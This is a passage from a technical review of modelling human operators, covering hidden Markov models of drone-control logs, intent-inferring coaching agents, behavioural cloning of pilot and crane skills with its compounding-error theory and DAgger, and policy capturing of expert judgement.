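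Speech is also the most sensitive thing to record. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has long wanted limits on continuous recording in control rooms. Its *Ambient Workplace Recording* cites a 1994 definition that covers sound and video of controllers' conversation and surroundings. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, IFATCA (2008) argued that existing radio and intercom recordings were enough to investigate incidents, and objected mainly because of controllers' rights and privacy as citizens. IFATCA's *Use of Recorded Data* (2026) accepts that ambient recording can improve safety investigations, but recommends allowing it only for those investigations, with agreed retention periods and clear access rules.

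Under a policy that limits recordings to safety investigations, a developer could not simply reuse them to train an agent. Controllers who think a log might be used to discipline them may also follow the manual more closely while it is running, and the modeller would then miss the short-cuts they normally take.

### Hidden Markov models of operator logs

A log of clicks describes behaviour poorly until someone groups the clicks into activities. Selecting an aircraft, adding a waypoint and changing a destination are probably all part of planning a route, but the log doesn't label them as planning. A hidden Markov model treats the activity as a hidden state and the clicks as evidence of it.

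The model has three sets of probabilities. Initial probabilities describe which state the operator starts in. Transition probabilities describe how likely each state is to follow each other state. Emission probabilities describe how likely each state is to produce each kind of click. The probability of a particular series of states s and clicks o is the product

π(s₁)·b(o₁|s₁) × a(s₁→s₂)·b(o₂|s₂) × a(s₂→s₃)·b(o₃|s₃) × …

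where π is the initial probability, a the transition probability and b the emission probability. Adding up this product over every possible series of states gives the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce the recorded clicks.

Suppose an agent models the operator as either planning a route or searching a camera image, and currently gives planning a probability of 60%. The operator then selects a point on the map. If the operator makes such a click 30% of the time when planning and 5% when searching, the agent calculates 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for planning and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for searching, so the probability of planning rises to 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%. The agent can then use transition probabilities to predict the operator's state at the next click. If the operator switches from planning to searching with a probability of 0.3, and continues searching with a probability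 of 0.6, the chance of searching at the next click is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 33%.

Modellers usually estimate these probabilities from the logs with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts with arbitrary values and uses them to calculate how probable each state was at each recorded click. It then counts transitions and clicks in fractions, so a click that was 90% likely to come from planning adds 0.9 to the count for planning and 0.1 to the count for searching. The algorithm calculates new probabilities from these counts and repeats the process until the fit stops improving. The result may be better than similar solutions without being the best overall, so modellers run the algorithm from many starting points.

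More states always allow a closer fit, even if they describe accidents of the data. To choose the number, modellers often use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2·ln L + P·ln K

L is the likelihood, P the number of parameters and K the number of observations. The model with the lowest value is preferred, so an additional state has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its parameters.

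The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present one. This is false of people, who remember what they did a minute ago. Boussemart tested models that took account of two or three states and found that, with only a few thousand clicks to learn from, the better fit did not justify the extra complexity.

### Why timing matters

An ordinary hidden Markov model also makes an assumption about time that is harder to defend. Suppose that at each step the operator stays in the same state with a probability of 0.9. The probability that a stay lasts exactly n steps is

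0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1

The mean stay is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, but the most likely stay is a single step, with a probability of 10%. A stay of exactly ten steps has a probability of only 3.9%, and more than half of all stays end within seven steps. A single step remains the most likely stay even if the mean is raised, because each additional step multiplies the probability by a number below one.

The ordinary model doesn't fit how people search images. A search takes at least a few seconds, and most searches probably last about the same time. The model also predicts the same average time remaining however long the operator has already searched. If the mean is ten steps, an operator who has been searching for 30 steps has, on average, another ten to go. An agent could not use this forecast to choose a good moment to interrupt.

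A hidden semi-Markov model gives each state j its own distribution of durations, d_j(u). When the operator enters state j, the model draws a duration u from this distribution, keeps the operator there for u steps, and then moves the operator to a different state. The distribution can peak at 25 seconds and assign almost no probability to a stay of half a second.

This flexibility requires many more parameters. A hidden Markov model with n states and d kinds of click has n + n² + dn parameters. If the semi-Markov model stores a separate probability for every duration up to M steps, it adds nM. With five states, 24 kinds of click and durations of up to 90 steps, the total rises from 150 to 600. Computing time for each pass through the data grows roughly with M², a factor of about 8,100 here. A modeller can avoid most of the extra parameters by assuming that each state's durations follow a bell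 curve, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. The total is then 160, but the model can no longer accurately represent a state whose durations don't fit a bell curve.

### A model of people controlling several drones

Boussemart and Cummings tested these models on recordings from an earlier experiment. After a tutorial and some practice, each of 49 participants spent ten minutes controlling a simulated team of unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles. High-altitude aircraft identified targets. The participant sent a medium-altitude aircraft or an underwater vehicle to each target, then panned and zoomed its camera image to look for a particular object. An automatic planner chose each vehicle's next target, sometimes poorly, and the participant could overrule it. Participants also had to route vehicles around threat areas that appeared on the map.

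The researchers sorted clicks by type of vehicle and type of operation into a four-by-six grid. They fitted the models to 46 participants' records and kept three for testing, with 10,000 fitting runs for each number of states. The ordinary model used 3,420 events. The semi-Markov model required evenly spaced time steps, so it used 54,368 half-second steps.

The semi-Markov model that scored best on the Bayesian information criterion had five states, with a single bell curve for each state's duration. Three states were planning, one for each kind of vehicle, and the other two were searching images from the medium-altitude aircraft and from the underwater vehicles. The algorithm separated planning from searching without being given that distinction. Planning lasted about 8 seconds on average, while searching lasted 28.5 seconds for the aircraft and 22.5 for the underwater vehicles.

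The transitions also made sense. After searching an image from a medium-altitude aircraft, participants next planned for the same kind of aircraft with a probability of 0.79. After planning for it, they began an image search with a probability of 0.72. For underwater vehicles, the probability of moving from planning to an image search was only 0.33, presumably because those vehicles are slow and participants had time to do something else before the vehicle arrived.

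Boussemart and Cummings scored the model's predictions on a scale from 50 to 100, so the scores are not percentages of correct predictions. Predictions of action type received the most credit if the participant's actual action was first on the model's list, less for each place down to fifth, and no credit below that. Predictions of timing received full credit if the action came within one standard deviation of the predicted time. The five-state model scored 78.3 for action type, 97.3 for timing and 88.1 when the two counted equally.

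The score for actions is modest, since a model that always ranked the actual action third would score 80. The timing score overstates the model's accuracy because it allows a generous error of one standard deviation either way. If durations followed the fitted bell curves exactly, about 68% of predictions would earn full marks without using any information about the particular case. When the allowance was reduced to below 0.03 standard deviations, the timing score fell to between 55 and 60. The model can therefore distinguish an eight-second activity from a 25-second one well, but it cannot predict to the second when a participant will act.

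In a separate comparison, an ordinary hidden Markov model with eight states predicted actions slightly better than the five-state model, scoring 83.0 against 79.5. Boussemart and Cummings recommend the ordinary model unless timing matters. Timing often does matter in supervisory control, and being able to forecast when the operator will be free seems worth the loss of a few points.

The participants were not skilled operators, and Boussemart acknowledges that their training fell far short of what normally counts as expertise. Experts might be easier to model because they have settled habits, or harder because they act less often and adapt more to circumstances. He also fitted models to teams of three and five people, and found that the ordinary models handled the added complexity better than the semi-Markov ones. His team models put everyone's actions into one sequence, so they could miss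 a person who had stopped working if colleagues kept clicking.

### Should experts label the states?

Baum–Welch is unsupervised, meaning that it finds states without using labels. In the supervised alternative, someone labels each stretch of the log, and the model's probabilities are then calculated by simple counting. *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings* (Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) compares the two approaches on the same 49 records, using four labels: normal navigation, monitoring, visual search and avoiding threats in advance.

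The unsupervised model gave a higher likelihood than either of two supervised ones. Neither supervised model had a separate state for high-altitude aircraft, although participants had to use those aircraft before they could send others to unknown targets. The unsupervised model grouped them in one state with image searches by underwater vehicles. Boussemart and colleagues conclude that labelling introduces human bias, because nobody can observe what an operator is thinking.

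The comparison put supervised learning at a disadvantage. No expert was available to label the data, because having one person control so many vehicles was a futuristic arrangement. The researchers instead derived labels from a task analysis, but these covered only about 80% of the sequences. They dropped the rest, and they acknowledge that better labels might have changed the result. Measuring likelihood should also favour Baum–Welch, which searches directly for probabilities that make the clicks likely, whereas supervised learning sets its probabilities by counting from the labels.

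Unsupervised fitting did not reveal what participants were thinking either. The same 49 records produced four states in this study, and eight or five in the other, depending on the type of model and the details of fitting. The number of states should not change so easily if they were real mental activities, so they are better understood as useful summaries of which clicks go together. People still influence the states by deciding how to sort the clicks beforehand and by naming the states afterwards.

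### A display that warns a supervisor

A model of an operator's usual behaviour can alert someone when the operator departs from that behaviour. In *The design of a HSMM-based operator state monitoring display*, Castonia built such a warning system for the supervisor of a small team. In the trial, each participant monitored three operators running the drone simulation and also had a secondary task. Some participants saw only the operators' screens. Others also had a display with a score for how well the model was predicting each operator, a forecast, and an alert when the score fell too low.

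With one alert at a time, the display helped supervisors make more accurate decisions, respond faster and make fewer wrong interventions. With several alerts at once, it still reduced wrong interventions but did not improve accuracy or total response time. Performance on the secondary task showed no evidence that the display increased workload.

This is encouraging evidence that a statistical model of operators can help a person in real time. However, the benefit was smaller in the harder condition, when a busy supervisor would most want help. Boussemart suggests that people may have been reluctant to intervene without an alert, and reports that some found the graphs difficult to understand. Supervisors who wait for alerts could miss a problem the model does not detect.

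### Inferring how an operator wants the work done

The states in these models describe what an operator is doing, but an agent sharing the work may also need to know how the operator wants it done. For example, two pilots may both be following a truck, one trying to save fuel and the other trying to stay ready for a sudden turn. An agent that plans the route should treat them differently.

Schneider's Operationalized Intent framework represents such preferences as a ranking of quality goals, which are aims that shape how people carry out a task. His analysis of drone missions produced nine, including staying airborne as long as possible, arriving at a target on time and keeping the aircraft manoeuvrable. The goals compete because speed and manoeuvrability both use up fuel. A separate program would continuously estimate the ranking and pass it to all the agents. The operator could correct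 the ranking.

Seven experienced drone operators, four pilots and three sensor operators with a mean of 1,489 flight hours, each flew three simulated missions. The missions included equipment failures, new targets and firefights. At five to seven points in each mission the experimenter paused the simulation and asked the operator to rank the nine goals. Schneider measured the difference between two rankings by adding up how far each goal had moved:

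divergence = 2·Σ|R_A − R_B| / (n² − 1)

R_A and R_B are a goal's ranks in the two lists, and n is the number of goals, here nine. If n is even, the denominator is n². Identical rankings score 0, and the maximum is 1. Swapping only the top and bottom goals gives 2 × 16/80 = 0.4, and two random rankings score about 0.67 on average.

Operators changed their priorities a good deal within a mission, and an operator's two most different rankings were generally more than 0.4 apart. Operators in the same situation also disagreed with each other, with differences significantly above 0.4 at 12 of the 19 points Schneider compared, although at nearly every point they agreed more than random rankings would. An agent that assumed a standard set of priorities would therefore often be wrong about the person it was working with, even among these seven colleagues from one squadron.

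Schneider then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to estimate the ranking from 113 features describing the aircraft, its sensors, the weather and the operator's use of the interface. He kept five whole missions for testing, because dividing the data randomly would have put almost identical neighbouring moments in both the training and test sets. A trial of random division gave unrealistically good results.

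The median divergence between estimated and actual rankings was between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on the features included. The estimates were much better than chance and about as close to an operator's ranking as other operators' rankings were. The most successful version used the operator's identity and current top-ranked goal as inputs. Its divergence from the operator's ranking was below the interquartile range of divergences between colleagues for 41% of estimates and above it for 16%. Some of the improvement came from including the top goal, which is part of the ranking being estimated, but asking an operator for one priority is a small demand if it helps several agents.

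The estimator handled sudden changes badly. In one mission it did not respond when the operator lost contact with the aircraft, because its features did not include the state of the radio link. It also missed a generator failure that was in the data. The estimates were particularly poor for two test missions, both from operators whose priorities had differed most from their colleagues'. Schneider describes their perspective as different rather than wrong. The study tested only the estimates, not whether agents that acted on them would improve a team's work.

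### From inferred intent to coaching

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested Socratic, an agent that coaches teams. It watches two teammates, infers what each intends to do next, and interrupts if their plans conflict badly enough.

The model of a team member has two parts. A policy gives the probability of each action, given the person's intent and situation, and a second set of probabilities describes how the intent changes. This resembles a hidden Markov model with the intent as the hidden state, but the probabilities also depend on the situation. Behavioural cloning, which learns a policy from recorded situations and actions, usually has no hidden variable for intent, so it may average the behaviour of people who were pursuing different plans.

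Seo and colleagues used two games. In Movers, a person and a robot must carry three heavy boxes to a truck as quickly as possible, and neither can carry a box alone. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine have 30 time steps to rescue seven people from three sites. They can reach one of the sites only by repairing a bridge together. Players can see only part of the scene and cannot talk to each other. They fail mainly by going to different places when they should be together, or to the same place when they should split up.

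Forty people provided training data by playing each game four times with a robot partner. They marked their intended destination on the screen during play, then watched a replay and corrected any mistakes. This method recorded intent unusually directly, and it worked because an intent in these games is just a destination. The software also allowed key actions only at the selected destination, so what players marked could hardly differ from what they did. The learning algorithm used 30% of these labels and inferred the rest.

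The researchers checked the model by giving it an intent and simulating what a person would do. The simulated player completed the intended part of the task 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood. It carried a box to the truck in 99.6% of simulations but reached the campsite in Flood in 38%. In most failures it accomplished nothing within 20 steps, which is less misleading than doing the wrong thing.

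During play, Socratic compares the result it expects from the players' inferred intents with the result it expects if they follow the best shared plan. It intervenes if

g(x*|s) − g(x̂|s) > c + δ

Here g is the expected score in situation s, x̂ the inferred intents, x* the best combination of intents, c the penalty for an interruption and δ an extra margin. In Movers, c was 1 and δ was 5, so the coach interrupted for a conflict likely to waste ten steps but not for one likely to waste four. At each interruption, the game paused and the coach suggested a destination, which the player could ignore.

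In a randomised trial with 30 people in each group, coached teams scored 90.8 in Movers and uncoached teams 78.6, after subtracting a penalty for interruptions. This means coached teams finished in about 55 steps instead of 71. In Flood, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 people and uncoached teams 5.3. Both differences were statistically significant. The coach interrupted only about four times per game in Movers and twice in Flood. Players rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 in Movers and 3.3 in Flood, where they viewed its timing less favourably. One player complained of wasting moves because a suggestion came late.

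The trial provides good evidence that the whole system helps, but how much the model of intent contributes is less clear. Socratic had a full view of the scene and the players did not, so some of the benefit may have come from better information. A comparison with a coach that had the same full view but did not infer intents would have separated the two effects. The teammate was also a robot with a programmed policy, which is much easier to model than a second person.

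Socratic's learning algorithm stores its probabilities in tables, which become unmanageable in complex tasks. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) introduces a successor, DTIL, which replaces the tables with neural networks. DTIL adjusts simulated team members until each combination of observation, action and subtask occurs about as often as in the recordings. This reduces the build-up of small errors over a long task and lets DTIL model teams that do the same job in different ways. DTIL modelled team behaviour better than earlier methods in several collaborative tasks, but Socratic's trial did not use it.

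### When an unusual action is the right one

All the models of usual behaviour have difficulty with unusual events. Boussemart and Cummings give the example of an operator who faces several system failures at once. If the training data contain no such case, the model predicts badly and its score falls, even if the operator responds perfectly. A low score therefore means only that the operator is behaving differently from the people in the recordings.

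This could produce many misleading alerts. Suppose that in 1,000 periods of work, operators make a serious error in 5, respond well to a rare event in 15, and work as usual in the other 980. A model that flags 80% of the first two groups and 2% of the third would issue about 36 alerts, only four of them for errors. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms from ordinary work, but it could not separate the errors from the good responses, because the model assigns both equally low probabilities.

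Common mistakes cause the opposite problem. If most of the people recorded ignored threat areas, the model would classify ignoring them as normal and issue no alert. Boussemart and Cummings accept that their models cannot show what an operator ought to do without separate information about performance. They found no formal method for setting the threshold, and leave a human supervisor to decide whether a deviation is good or bad.

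Socratic avoids part of the difficulty by intervening when a plan is likely to lose points, however common or rare the plan is. This works in a game because the rules set in advance how points are scored. A control room has no agreed score, and an unforeseen failure may also change how the plant or the traffic behaves, which would make the coach's forecast unreliable. If the controller suddenly sends an aircraft on a longer route to avoid a thunderstorm, an agent with no data on the storm would class her decision as both unusual and wasteful.

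## Laboratory studies of copied control skill

In behavioural cloning, a learning program fits a policy to recordings of a skilled person's work, and the policy then operates the controls by itself. Its errors can therefore do harm more directly than those of a model that only predicts what a person will do. A predictive model can misjudge an air traffic controller's detour round a thunderstorm without doing harm, because she still chooses the route. The first results in behavioural cloning date mostly from the 1990s, but researchers are still working on the failures that came with them.

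### Showing a skill instead of describing it

Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, credits the first demonstration of behavioural cloning to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who cloned the skill of balancing a pole on a moving cart in 1990. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, credit Donald Michie with the name but think Donaldson probably tried the idea as early as 1964.

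A later pole-balancing experiment, described in Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, shows why the method is useful. Eight students learned to bring the cart to the middle of its track without dropping the pole. They could only push left or right with a fixed force, and they saw four bars on a screen without knowing what they were controlling. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill down as a computer program. After about a week and many versions, none of their programs worked, although control theory offers a solution that fits on one line. One of the two later made two particularly careful ten-second recordings of his own control, and a learning program used them to produce several control programs that worked.

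The clone that Bratko examined closely, however, did not copy the student faithfully. It changed direction about five times as often as the student, who usually pushed one way for five to eight time steps before changing. This hardly matters if the only goal is to keep the pole up, but a person sharing the task with this clone would find its moves hard to anticipate.

### Learning to fly

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie applied cloning to a simulated Cessna. Three people each flew the same route 30 times with a mouse and keyboard. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left towards the runway, lined up, descended and landed.

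Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the aircraft's position, height, speed and angles, along with the settings of the elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps. A flight could produce up to 1,000 entries, and the full set had about 90,000. Pilots respond to something they saw at least a second earlier, and the log cannot show exactly what, so the researchers paired each action with an earlier state of the aircraft. They also deleted most of the positions the stick only passed through, because these would have outnumbered the deliberate settings.

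They then split every flight into its seven stages and kept the three pilots' data apart, since one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, and a mixture of the two might do neither properly. For each stage, an induction program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one for each control, so each pilot's autopilot had 28 trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about the readings that ends in an action, and simple ones are easy to read. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off levelled the stick if the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise pulled back hard once the aircraft was moving. Because the controls took effect after a delay, the nose usually ended up at 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved.

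The data contained many slips, and an unpruned tree grows extra branches to account for them. The researchers kept cutting branches and testing each version in the simulator until the tree could no longer control the aircraft, then used the smallest version that could. In these tests the trees ran as the simulator's autopilot, and hand-written code decided which stage the flight had reached. The software delayed the trees' output to match the pilot's reaction time and averaged successive settings so that the stick did not jump.

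The resulting autopilots could complete the whole flight, which is impressive for rules that nobody wrote by hand. But the researchers also used those same simulator flights to choose the trees, so the result does not show how often a newly built tree would fly the aircraft successfully.

### Clones that outperform their source

The autopilots flew very smoothly, without the slips and corrections in the pilots' logs. Researchers call this the clean-up effect. Sammut attributes it to pruning, which discards actions that a person took inconsistently or only to correct a lapse of attention. Errors that vary from case to case tend to cancel out, leaving the steady policy. In the flight study, averaging the stick settings probably added some smoothness too.

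Urbančič and Bratko found the effect in a 1994 study of container cranes, where the result is easier to measure. Volunteers used a simulator to move a load that hung by a rope from a trolley, and had to stop it at a target without any swing. Beginners slow down and wait for the swing to die away. Experienced operators let the load swing ahead of the trolley and then catch up with it just above the target. Six volunteers saw a picture of the crane, while another six saw only the values of six variables and did not know that the system was a crane. The second group did just as well. Sammut concludes that a physical picture of the crane gave no advantage, although groups of six are too small to rule out a modest one. Some of the clones performed better than the people whose recordings they were built from.

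Bratko reports that the effect appeared in every domain studied, but only occasionally. The success of cloning also depends on whose recordings are used. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes six volunteers who each practised on the crane simulator for 200 trials. Some became fast but less reliable, while others stayed slow and safe. Suc and Bratko say that the slower, more cautious recordings were by far the most useful for cloning with decision-tree methods, because the fast operators relied on exact timing to cancel the large swings they had caused. Developers who want to copy the best operator may therefore find that operator's skill the hardest to clone.

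One early study comes much closer to supervisory control. Kerr and Kibira, whose 1994 work Sammut reviews, cloned a person who assigned workers to the stations of a telephone assembly line. The clone learned from 200 shifts and then ran 25 simulated shifts with random variations. It achieved significantly better throughput than a scheduler based on traditional optimisation, and did at least as well as the person. However, a hand-written list of events, such as equipment breakdowns and overfull storage areas, determined when to reassign people. The clone therefore didn't have to learn when to intervene, which is part of an air traffic controller's skill, only where to send workers.

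### Brittleness and its remedies

According to Suc and Bratko, the share of tree-based clones that worked at all was "typically well below 50%". Those that worked were brittle, meaning they could fail after a small change in the starting position or a disturbance along the way.

Sammut explains this with the example of straight and level flight. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few examples of how to get back to them. Arentz (1994) added random disturbances such as turbulence to the simulator while people were flying, and the resulting clones were much more robust. This method is suited to simulators, because no control room would disturb live traffic to collect better data.

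Suc and Bratko tried a more ambitious remedy, which was to stop copying actions directly. They learned two things separately: the trajectory the operator was trying to follow, and the dynamics of the crane, meaning how it responds to the controls. From one recording by the fastest operator, a program that searches for equations found

v = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ

Here v is the trolley's next desired speed, X is its position in metres and φ is the angle of the rope. When the rope hangs straight, the desired speed rises from 0.9 metres per second at the start to about 2.0 at 25 metres, then falls to roughly zero at the target at 60 metres. The last term damps the swing by speeding the trolley up as the angle grows and slowing it down as the angle shrinks.

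A second model, fitted to recorded states close to the current one, predicts the effect of a given force. At each time step, the control program picks the force that should bring the trolley closest to the desired speed. If the trolley starts from a new position, a direct clone may have no similar example to copy, but the equation still gives a speed for that position.

To find out how much the exact numbers mattered, Suc and Bratko kept only the general shape of the strategy (speed up, then slow down, and move with the swing) and filled in the details at random. With altered starting positions and rope angles, 162 of 180 runs succeeded, the same proportion as from the original start. They then added more knowledge of the task, including a requirement to travel fast. All 180 new versions succeeded, taking 48 seconds on average, compared with 51 for the best human run. These versions optimised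 human behaviour, but part of the improvement came from knowledge the researchers added, and the human strategy came from a single volunteer.

People can benefit from similar tuning. One of Urbančič's volunteers cut his best time from about 76 seconds to 57 after comparing notes with the others. He kept the same general strategy and attributed the improvement to learning one number he had not known.

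Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, made a similar split for the flight task. One set of rules gave the goal, such as how far to raise the nose at a given height, and another gave the effect of each control setting. For take-off, the new method needed one recorded flight instead of 30 and produced 65 lines of code instead of 221, but it had not yet matched the older clone at landing. Suc and Bratko (2000), in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, report that splitting the problem usually works better than direct cloning.

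### How small mistakes compound

Brittleness matters more because a clone's own mistakes take it into unfamiliar situations. Suppose a clone of the air traffic controller turns an aircraft slightly late. The aircraft is now somewhere she would not have let it go, so her recordings contain no example of what to do next. The clone's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and another mistake takes the aircraft even further from the situations in the data. This is compounding error, a form of distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions. It also affects clones that serve as human proxies in cooperative games.

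Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The clone's total cost can then exceed the expert's by at most

T²ε

If a clone disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001) on a task of 100 steps (T = 100), then T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10. The clone's errors could therefore do as much damage as ten completely failed steps out of the hundred.

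The square arises because an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. In the example, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is about 9.5%. If the first mistake spoiled that step and every later one, the average loss would be about five steps, within the limit of ten, compared with 0.1 steps if each mistake spoiled only its own step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show what changes if the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself. The limit on the extra cost is then

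uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the example the limit is 0.1u. If the expert can repair any mistake almost at once, u is about 1 and the limit is 0.1, a hundredth of the limit for cloning. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the limit is again 10. For the two airliners, u would be small if a second instruction could correct a late turn and large if there was no room left to turn.

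The comparison also assumes the same error rate ε in both cases. A rate of one in a thousand may be much harder to achieve in the odd situations a learner gets into than in the orderly ones an expert maintains.

### DAgger and its demands on the expert

For a learner to make few errors in the situations it reaches, someone has to supply the right actions for those situations. Ross and colleagues devised a procedure for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It begins with ordinary cloning from the expert's recordings. The clone then performs the task while the software records every situation it reaches, and the expert says what they would have done in each. The software adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take the controls part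 of the time so that a poor policy does not fill the data with irrelevant situations.

In one test, a human expert taught a program to steer a go-kart in a video game, on a track with no barriers. With ordinary cloning, recording more laps did not improve the program's driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the program almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in, while DAgger's policy learned to get free.

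The kart test ran for 20 rounds of about 1,000 labelled points each. At five points per second, this took a little over an hour of driving, which is a reasonable amount to ask of an expert. Supervisory work is much slower. If an air traffic controller labelled one point per minute, with one 100-minute session per round, 20 rounds would produce 2,000 labels and take more than 33 hours of simulated traffic. The formal guarantee may require many more rounds, since the number grows roughly in proportion to uT.

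Her answers might also be less reliable than her actions. The right answer would usually be "nothing yet", but whether it was right would depend on what she planned to do later, and she would have no plan for traffic someone else was directing. The clone would have to make its mistakes in a simulator. DAgger therefore suits tasks where the expert can answer quickly and the learner can fail safely. Its guarantee applies only to the kinds of situation that came up in training.

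### Which failures persist

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made the theory more precise, and some of the results for continuous control are less favourable than before. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied tasks in which an action can take any value in a range, such as the angle of a stick. They proved that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine is stable, meaning that it settles by itself after a disturbance. The result covers any method that learns only from an expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy without randomness.

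The proof relies on recordings that can fit two different machines, even though the corrections that steady one would destabilise the other. A learner without information about which machine it is controlling cannot both imitate the expert and be safe on both. In a simulation of a system designed to be difficult, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. More elaborate policies did better, but all eventually did worse than leaving the controls alone.

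Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to limit these errors. One is action chunking, in which the policy carries out a short series of actions before it checks the situation again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by a random process and can represent several ways of doing a task. Ordinary cloning also works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, as Arentz's turbulence spread them in 1994. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines action chunking with exploratory data collection, and explains that fitting an expert's recordings guarantees a match only near the paths the expert took. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the machine itself is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

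The outlook for cloning is better when the actions are separate choices, as they often are for a supervisor who accepts an advisory or reassigns a vehicle. In such tasks the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, as in the T² bound. Foster, Block and Misra question whether even that growth occurs in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Simchowitz and colleagues cite their finding that, with a suitable measure of training error, the error may not grow with the length of the task at all. This removes one objection to cloning supervisors, but the policy must still learn the expert's choices accurately.

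Recent research has also returned to the idea of learning where the expert is heading before working out the action. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (2026) analyses policies that first predict a future state and then choose an action that leads to it. Knowing the destination removes some of the uncertainty about the action, but a wrong prediction introduces error. The method therefore needs more data than ordinary cloning unless its predictions are accurate enough. A similar trade-off probably applied to the crane, where a badly inferred trajectory would have consistently sent the trolley to the wrong place.

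Brittleness outside the recorded situations is the one early failure that clearly persists, although developers now know better which data and policies reduce it. Clones are, if anything, harder to understand than before. Sammut left neural networks out of his review because their output is often hard to interpret, and most newer policies are neural networks. An instructor could read the take-off tree and object to the 4 degrees, but a diffusion policy has no such line to check.

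## Studies of captured expert judgement

Many of an operator's decisions are separate judgements, such as which pair of converging aircraft is most urgent, or whether to continue an unsteady landing approach. These are easier to copy than the continuous control of a crane because, in most studies, the next case does not depend on the last answer, so mistakes cannot compound. Psychologists were modelling such judgements decades before anyone trained a program to imitate a pilot's control of an aircraft. Their method, policy capturing, fits a statistical model to an expert's judgements of many described cases.

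### From cases to a policy

The analyst starts by choosing cues, the pieces of information that might affect the judgement. Suppose the analyst wants to know how an air traffic controller decides which conflict to deal with first. After interviewing her, the analyst picks three cues: how far apart the two aircraft will pass if nobody acts, how many minutes remain, and how many other aircraft are nearby.

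The controller then rates the urgency of 200 described conflicts from 0 to 100. Recorded traffic is a poor source of cases because its cues tend to vary together. If close passes happen mostly when the sector is full, the analyst cannot tell which of the two worries her. The analyst can instead invent cases that vary one cue at a time, although some combinations will look absurd to an expert. Repeating a few cases without telling her is also useful because it shows how consistent her ratings are.

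Next, the analyst fits a model. A linear model gives each cue a weight, and the result might be

urgency = 90 − 8 × (miles apart) − 3 × (minutes left) + 2 × (other aircraft)

Two aircraft that will pass 4 miles apart in five minutes, with six others nearby, score 90 − 32 − 15 + 12 = 55. Each mile of separation lowers the score by as much as four nearby aircraft raise it.

The last step is to test the model by predicting her ratings of new cases. A model with many weights can match the original ratings closely by fitting random variation that will not recur in new cases. Even a model that predicts well may not describe how she thinks. She might deal with everything under five minutes first and only then compare distances, yet a weighted sum could still come close to most of her ratings.

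### When the model beats the expert

In judgmental bootstrapping, a model is fitted to an expert's judgements and then used in place of the expert. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Yntema and Torgerson. The psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes later found that such a model can be more accurate than the expert, even though it is fitted only to the expert's answers, not to outcomes.

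This happens because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted judge rates the same case differently on different days, while the model always rates it the same. The clean-up effect in cloned control skill has a similar cause.

Suppose the captured policy's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with what actually happens, and the expert's judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the policy. If the expert departs from the policy only at random, the expert's correlation with the outcome is

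0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Replacing the expert with the captured policy raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.6. This calculation assumes that the policy is applied with perfect consistency, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* points out that a human judge is never perfectly consistent.

The argument fails if the expert departs from the policy for good reasons. Let k be the correlation between the departures and the outcome. The expert's score is then

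0.8 × 0.6 + √(1 − 0.8²) × k = 0.48 + 0.6k

With k = 0.2 the expert and the model are equally accurate. With k = 0.3 the expert scores 0.66, and replacing the expert with the model makes the judgements worse.

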